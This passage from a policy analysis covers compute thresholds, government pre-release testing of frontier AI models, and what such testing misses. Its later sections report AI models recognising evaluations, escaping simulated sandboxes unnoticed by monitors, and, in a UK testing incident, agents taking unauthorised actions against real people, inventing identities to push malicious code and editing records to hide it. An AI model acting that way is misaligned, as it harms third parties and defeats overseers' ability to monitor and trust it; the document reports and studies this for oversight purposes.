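Computation used to run a model after training is harder to deal with. A model can often solve a harder problem if it works longer or makes many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation for each answer can make up for about 100 times less computation in training. Within limits, then, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. They suggest that regulators take this into account, but nobody knows during training how much computation future users will use. A model that is harmless with an ordinary amount of computation may be dangerous when a government or a rich criminal group runs it with much more.

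Splitting a training run between cloud companies makes its total computation harder to check, although the law still counts the whole run. Ansari describes how cloud companies could add up each customer's chip use and raise a warning at a set fraction of the threshold. Unless the companies shared their totals, a customer could stay below the warning level at each one.

### What a 10^26 rule would have missed in 2026

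On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave the clearest evidence so far that the American threshold is too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that it had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

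In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning. Counting later training stages more strictly would therefore not have put these models over the threshold.

A rule requiring notice of runs above 10^26 would thus have missed more than half of Anthropic's releases in 2026, including some of the strongest models in the world when they came out. SB 53 requires a public report when a company releases a new model above the threshold, so it would not have required reports on these models either. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but an equally efficient company that preferred secrecy would not have to.

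The rule would probably have covered Anthropic's largest models. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, a publicly released model of the same class, took more than 10^26 operations to train, while several versions of the smaller Claude Opus took less. If so, officials would have had notice of the model whose hacking skill caused alarm in April. Nesov also suggested that if Fable took about 3 × 10^26 operations, newer methods might produce an equally capable model with about 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate would also cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third in about seven months.

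Anthropic would still have had some duties as a company, because under SB 53 a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. But many of the duties apply only to the models above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a large developer's safety framework to cover each of its frontier models, and a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not be one.

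The European threshold would have covered more models. Kaplan did not give a figure for each model, so it is impossible to say whether the threshold would have covered them all.

Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify the size of a run. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training computation, and many of those models are among the newest and most capable. When developers don't publish a figure, researchers estimate it from details such as the number of chips and the length of the run. For Claude, those estimates were usually too high, so an official who relied on them would have thought the threshold was working better than it was.

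Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a company can use it for thousands of small experiments that lead to better methods, without any of them coming near 10^26 operations.

### Tests based on money

Lawmakers can instead use revenue or spending to decide which companies to cover. These figures are in the accounts before a training run begins, and auditors already check them. If a law relied on them alone, a developer couldn't avoid coverage by training more efficiently.

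Most proposals combine thresholds for revenue or spending with one for training operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, which would face outside assessments, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion.

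Anthropic (2026) proposed a different test in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June. It would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations, provided the developer either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The proposed compute threshold is a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. Six months later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its own models fell below 10^26.

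Whether a law joins its criteria with "and" or "or" can decide whether it covers a company. A laboratory might spend $2 billion a year on research, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and have no product to sell. Anthropic's test would cover it. Under the FRONTIER Act it would not be a large developer, because it has no revenue, and under SB 53 it would not have the heavier duties for the same reason. Yet such a laboratory might well have a powerful model that only its own staff use.

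A company that earns $400 million a year, spends $800 million and trains an equally large model is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, which adds up three years of spending. But it falls below both of Anthropic's financial limits.

Tests based on money also miss small groups that build on someone else's expensive work. A start-up that downloads an open-weight model and trains it to be better at hacking may have spent very little. But a law based only on company size would cover a great deal of harmless work at large technology companies. Anthropic's figure reduces this problem by counting only revenue from AI, though companies that build AI into other products might disagree with officials about how much of their revenue comes from AI.

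A broader law could require every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI to report its largest planned runs, whatever their size. That would have covered Anthropic's more efficient models. It would also create more paperwork, and officials would have to choose which runs deserved attention.

### Tests based on ability

The most direct approach is to test what a model can do. Trump's Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as covered frontier models and so qualify for voluntary review. Such a test can identify a dangerous model no matter who made it or how much computation they used.

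But testing a model's abilities requires a working model and is much harder than counting operations. Heim and Koessler rejected ability as a first filter for both reasons. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but these may lack skills that only appear after reinforcement learning. A benchmark also misses dangers it does not cover. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the pass mark is set correctly.

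Anthropic says in its framework that governments may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do, because the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

A law could also use pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, to decide when a developer must report. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Developers can track loss during training, and it reflects improvements in efficiency that a count of operations misses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves by agreeing on limits based partly on loss and not passing each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

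Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. As Lorica notes, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pre-training would encourage laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost | Can it work before the model exists? |
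|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Very large runs by any developer | Efficient or distilled models; heavy computation during use | Keeping the line up to date | Yes, from the developer's plans |
| Revenue or spending | The biggest companies, whatever their methods | Small groups that build on others' models; companies without revenue, under some laws | Paperwork for harmless models, unless combined with another test | Yes, from past accounts |
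| Pre-training loss | Gains from more efficient pre-training | Gains from reinforcement learning | Agreeing on a common measurement and checking it | Only during training |
| Ability | Dangerous skills, however the developer produced them | Skills the test does not cover | Expert staff and secure testing | No, though developers can test unfinished versions |

Only the first two can give officials notice of a run before it starts. They cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but covering a harmless model matters less when the developer only has to send a notice. Even the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have been a small burden for businesses that spend billions on AI. A law can therefore set a low threshold for notice, such as 10^25, and use tests of ability to decide which models need more scrutiny. A low threshold is harder to justify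 if crossing it also brings outside audits or a delay before release.

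## How does a government get access to a model before release?

Officials need a working copy of a model to test it, and before release usually only the developer has one. No law in Britain or the United States makes a developer hand it over, so officials in both countries have signed agreements with the companies. The European Commission can now demand access under the AI Act, but a developer does not have to wait for the Commission's evaluation before releasing a model.

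### Testing by agreement

UK AISI cannot compel a company to submit a model or delay a release, but developers can choose to give it extensive access. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a live internet connection and with key safety classifiers switched off, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5 by then, but testers need the same access before a release to see what a model can do without restrictions. Such access also carries risk, as both models went on to target real people and organisations. The institute is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

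The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

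The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A finished product refuses many dangerous requests, so an official who tested only that version might not know whether the model lacked a skill or was refusing to use it. Users often find ways around such refusals, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them with further training. Officials also need the finished version to judge the product that the public will get.

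Testing can take place in classified environments. Some of it probably has to, since a good test question about nuclear weapons or attacks on foreign networks may itself be secret. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, a task force that CAISI convenes.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total also appears to include tests of models already on sale. NIST did not say how many evaluations preceded a release, how long they lasted or whether any of them changed a company's plans.

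Outsiders may learn less about these tests in future. Mahasenan (2026) reports in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that in June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models and to send the results through internal channels. If so, the ban was not total, because the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that came out later that month.

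Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) described NASA's hurry to comply. By November CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it leads only unclassified evaluations and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Most writing on the subject predates the change and uses the older name.

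### What CAISI is short of

NIST gave no figures for CAISI's staff or computing power when it announced the agreements, but proposals to strengthen the centre suggest where it is weak. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, OpenAI asks Congress to give the centre a permanent legal basis, enough money to do its work, powers to hire quickly at competitive salaries, and access to classified computers that can run frontier models.

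OpenAI published this blueprint on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order. Sixteen days later Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology published a close reading of it under the same title. Khan thinks skilled people and secure facilities are harder to get than ordinary computing power, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to use it to compete with AI companies' salaries.

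Faster hiring would not close that pay gap. The people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked at the companies that make them, and many CAISI staff may go back there. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff can move between CAISI and the companies. OpenAI proposed neither. CAISI's staff also need security clearances before the intelligence agencies can share what they know about subjects such as foreign hacking methods. Khan finds that the government has no working arrangements for bringing its secrets and experts into a Commerce Department test.

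### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump's order created a second route and did not mention CAISI or its agreements. It gave the work to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks; and CISA, which defends civilian networks. They only had to consult the Commerce Department.

The process begins with a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out advanced hacking. The agencies had 60 days to set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting White House advisers and CISA. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance what result would bring its model into the scheme. Under the order's text, a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor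 at hacking would not be covered.

A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered by the order. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect trade secrets and guard against theft by insiders. The developer and the government then together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. Anthropic itself picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview in April, but under the order officials would have a say in such choices.

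Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only what this section authorises, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Commerce could therefore use export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later without violating the letter of the order.

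### When the 30 days begin

Under the text that the White House published, the 30 days run back from the date when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which would normally come before the public release. Many reports, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe the 30 days as time before the public release.

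Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, officials could get it as early as 1 September, two months before the public. If the 30 days were instead counted back from the public release, officials would get the model on 2 October, a day after the partners. They could hardly use their own test results to help choose those partners.

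Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer that gave officials the model for three days would still be taking part.

An earlier draft, from May, reportedly allowed up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the cut "probably a good change", since 90 days is longer than a product cycle. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, had caught up with Mythos by early May, and its successor, GPT-5.6, was on general release by 9 July. With a 90-day review, officials could still have been testing one model when the company had the next one ready. The shorter period suits companies but leaves little time for tests that need long experiments or specialists from several agencies.

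The same commentary predicted that every frontier laboratory would take part whatever the order's wording, and called the scheme mandatory in practice.

### The framework that the public has not seen

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, due by 1 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration comments on a draft. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but would not reveal what was in the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

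Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on those meetings. They told reporters that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not make clear what counts as "state-of-the-art" or as a national security risk (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). Such a definition would give officials wide discretion. A company could not easily tell whether it covered a model slightly weaker than a rival's, or one strong in biology but ordinary at everything else.

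Nolan reports that officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than versions from the middle of training, so they would be testing something close to what customers will use. But by that stage the developer has paid to develop the model and planned the launch, so a serious finding would be harder to act on. Officials from several parts of the administration would run the review, with no single agency in charge.

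During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logging, and employees would have limited access to it. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which American state laws barely address. A month without its new model could slow a company's research as well as its sales, and a developer might reasonably offer a shorter review for that reason alone.

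The framework does not cover open-weight models, and expressly avoids restricting them after release. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. Another source in the article said the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

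American companies that publish their weights might welcome the exemption because it spares them the delay, but some worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Open-weight developers also do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The exemption leaves a large security gap, because a preview is most useful for a model that nobody can recall. Once the weights are public, officials can download the model, but it is too late to prepare for its release.

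### The dispute over secrecy

The order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. A White House official defended the decision not to publish it, telling Axios that leaving materials unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, was just as critical, describing a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Trahan, who also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do this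 work where people could see and question it.

Secrecy may also weaken the scheme. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining. The unbriefed companies are most likely to be smaller developers, whose models the government knows least about.

The White House has good reason to keep the test questions secret, and publishing the full security arrangements might help a thief. But those concerns don't justify withholding who runs the review, how long a company should expect to wait or how officials choose the partners.

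Pressure to publish the framework grew through the autumn. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right requested the text in a letter (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a records request and then sued. The government responded with 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for its release in early October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*), and the administration had not released it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* in Lawfare.

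One of those open questions, which Conner raises, is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters a great deal to Britain because UK AISI depends on American companies for most of the frontier models it tests. If officials in Washington must help choose who sees a covered model early, they might be able to make UK AISI wait until the public release. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that when Axios asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the White House and the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

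### Two designs for compulsory testing

Access now depends on goodwill, but Congress could make it a legal duty. OpenAI's blueprint and a Senate bill would both do this, but they differ on what happens when a company or an agency fails to meet its obligations.

Under the OpenAI plan, CAISI would first build up its staff and facilities. Congress would then require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with them in place. It could recommend changes but not forbid a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

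If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. The law would also define how much a model has to change before it needs a new evaluation, so companies could keep making small updates. Developers could still share the model with other outside testers in the meantime.

Evaluations before release would not show officials what a company does with a model it does not release. OpenAI therefore also proposes that private organisations certified by CAISI regularly assess powerful models in internal use and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Khan doubts that the country needs a new private industry for this when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could examine so few directly, which would also keep the companies from choosing and paying their own examiners.

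Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, including code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

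That comes close to licensing, but the ban applies to developers that refuse to cooperate, not to models that do badly in the tests. A company that had joined the programme and supplied everything requested could argue that it was free to release a model with alarming results. It might even argue that it did not have to wait for the results, since the bill sets no deadline for them. But the bill instructs the department to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress within about a year, so its sponsors clearly expected stronger powers to follow.

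The bill's threshold is outdated. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have required those models to go through the programme. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

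| Arrangement | Who tests | Must the developer take part? | Can it release before the tests end? | Can testers stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's agreements | UK AISI | No | Yes | No |
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI, with other agencies | No | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Several agencies; the NSA director decides which models count | No | Yes | No, but the government has other powers |
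| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Yes, for the most capable models | Only if CAISI misses its deadline | No |
| S. 2938 | Department of Energy | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Unclear | Only if the developer does not cooperate |

### Deadline, capacity and consequences

A deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but it can reduce safety if the agency lacks the capacity to finish its tests in time. OpenAI leaves the number of days to Congress. Suppose the law allows 30 days, and CAISI has two teams that each need three weeks to test a model. If three companies submit models on the same day, the first two tests would finish on day 21, and the third would run from day 22 to day 42. The third company could release its model on day 31, after nine days of testing. A company that wanted less scrutiny could submit its model when CAISI was busy.

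Khan calls this the central weakness of OpenAI's plan, because the requirement has the least force when CAISI is most overloaded. One remedy is to give CAISI enough money to keep up with every release. Another is to replace automatic permission with a limited extension. In the example, a single two-week extension would let CAISI finish the third test.

If every developer had to wait until the tests were over, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model for months without ever deciding that it was dangerous. The rule would then work much like licensing, and officials could use delay to punish a company they disliked. Any law that makes companies wait therefore needs a deadline that the agency can usually meet.

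Under OpenAI's plan, a company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to explain its decision publicly, and victims of severe harm could still hold it liable. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, which gives companies that want government contracts a reason to cooperate. These measures may be enough for ordinary faults, but Khan points out that they are weakest for the worst dangers, since neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a biological attack.

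The fine in S. 2938 looks heavier, but a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue might choose to pay the minimum of $1 million, since it takes in about $27 million a day. It would probably worry more about a court order enforcing the bar on deployment.

Trump's order sets no penalty, yet it may have more force than OpenAI's compulsory scheme. OpenAI had planned a wider launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and the general release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it. No law required OpenAI to do any of this. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic is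 an implicit threat to every other developer. A developer considering whether to refuse a preview cannot look up the consequences, because no public rule sets them.

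## What can testing before release find, and what does it miss?

Government testers with a working copy of a model can test what it can do, whether its safeguards prevent misuse, and how it behaves when nobody supervises it. So far they have been much better at finding dangerous abilities than at showing that a model is safe.

### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

Testers measure a model's ability by switching off its safeguards, giving it good tools and letting it try hard tasks many times. They check the safeguards by switching them back on and trying to get past them. They study the model's behaviour by giving it a long task, usually in a simulated workplace, with chances to cheat or do harm.

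Two Anthropic releases of September 2026 show why testers need to keep these questions apart. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted customers can use Mythos directly. A test of ability gives the same result for both, but the public's access to those abilities depends on how well Fable's safeguards work. Even if the safeguards stopped every malicious user, testers would still need to check whether the model might do something harmful during an ordinary task.

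| Question | What testers do | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Remove safeguards and set hard tasks | Abilities that better tools or more computation would bring out |
| Do its safeguards hold? | Attack the finished product | Methods of attack that the testers did not think of |
| How does it behave unsupervised? | Set long tasks with chances to misbehave | Whether it behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test |

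### What tests have found about ability

The best-known British result, from April 2026, concerns Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field where models were already improving fast. The institute tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a protected piece of data in a vulnerable system, and on simulated attacks that take many steps. It continued the trend of improvement on the challenges and made a significant advance on the simulated attacks, which matter more because a real intruder has to string many steps together. The tests gave officials their own evidence of an ability they would otherwise have known about mainly from Anthropic.

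Independent testers can also correct a developer's account of its model. In May 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The model looked roughly equal to the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it fell behind on others from CAISI's own collection. CAISI had committed to that collection beforehand, so it could not pick tests that made the model look weak. On several benchmarks, CAISI set a fixed limit on the tokens the model could use, and a user who allowed more might get better results.

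That summer CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. The assessment came too late to prepare anyone for GLM-5.2, but it gave officials an idea of how long they have after the release of a leading American model before anyone can download something as good.

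Judging when an ability becomes dangerous is harder. Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on difficult scientific problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that 13 of the 16 participants in the biology exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk.

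Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major releases, agreed with that decision but asked what score would have changed it. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and Mowshowitz doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Government testers have the same problem, because they can measure an improvement accurately without knowing how much improvement should worry them.

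### Safeguards and repairs

Testing safeguards is immediately useful because developers can fix the flaws testers find. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said its engineers had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that work by CAISI and UK AISI had led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

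Each of these repairs was worth making even if other flaws remained, but showing that no serious flaw is left is much harder. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote only that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", meaning one of the most serious ways past the safeguards. It had reason to be careful, since a dispute over the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 had led the US government to act against the company in June.

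### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose testers have a short time with a model and try 300 times to make its safeguards fail. They never succeed. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that the testers cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

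p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%

Under the statistical rule of three, if a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the limit is about 1%. If people used the model ten million times a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The real rate might be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to tell.

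To bring the limit down to one in a million, which would still mean ten failures a day, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. That is feasible for short questions that a computer can ask and grade. If each trial took an hour, testers would have to run more than 4,000 at once, day and night, to finish in 30 days.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. Someone who finds a method that works can repeat and share it, so a failure that almost never occurs in a random sample can become common within a day. NIST argues in AI 800-3, its guidance on the statistics of such tests, that evaluators should analyse their results with an explicit statistical model. That would at least make assumptions like these visible.

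A larger sample does not help if the model behaves differently whenever its inputs look like a test, because three million good results would show only how it behaves under testing.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. In UK AISI tests cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who relied on what the model wrote would have thought the problem was shrinking.

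UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

That figure measures suspicion, and a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. Anthropic uses a narrower measure. Its investigators check the model's internal signals for evidence that it treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that 43% of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached Anthropic's threshold, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

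According to Hobbhahn, a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they increased it. If Mythos 5.2 reacts the same way, its test results make it look safer than it is. Apollo Research (2026), the testing organisation where Hobbhahn works, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings so that they can detect awareness that a model does not put into words, and adjust it during tests. A government that can only send questions to a model and read the answers cannot do this.

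Models are also getting harder to monitor after release. Companies often monitor one AI model by having another read its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make this possible in UK AISI's pre-release tests and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best model could only do this for problems that would take about six minutes. Monitoring written reasoning reveals little about a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning down.

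In another experiment, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

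### How far a developer's own assurance can go

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic tries to combine its evidence into one judgement. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it would probably have noticed severe misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions), and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

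METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed the low risk mostly to limits on what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

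An assurance based on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. This review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they checked the company's argument without testing its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

### What happened in Britain's own tests

In late July 2026, UK AISI was running a hacking exercise with seven models when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

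In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

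UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the hacking filters. In a number of runs, it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. Nobody had told them either to deceive people or to avoid doing so.

The institute's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier. The institute had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It had not anticipated behaviour this severe, although Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June.

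A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a model takes unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unauthorised actions in 44 runs between them, but their true rate could still be nearly 7%. Even these ranges are too precise, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. The figures also don't measure the rate for ordinary customers, who get the models with the filters on.

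Test awareness may have made things worse in this case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less strongly. The paper therefore advises testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if a model wrote that nothing was real.

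Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but the tests could not show whether this was because they had better training or because they were more aware of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason.

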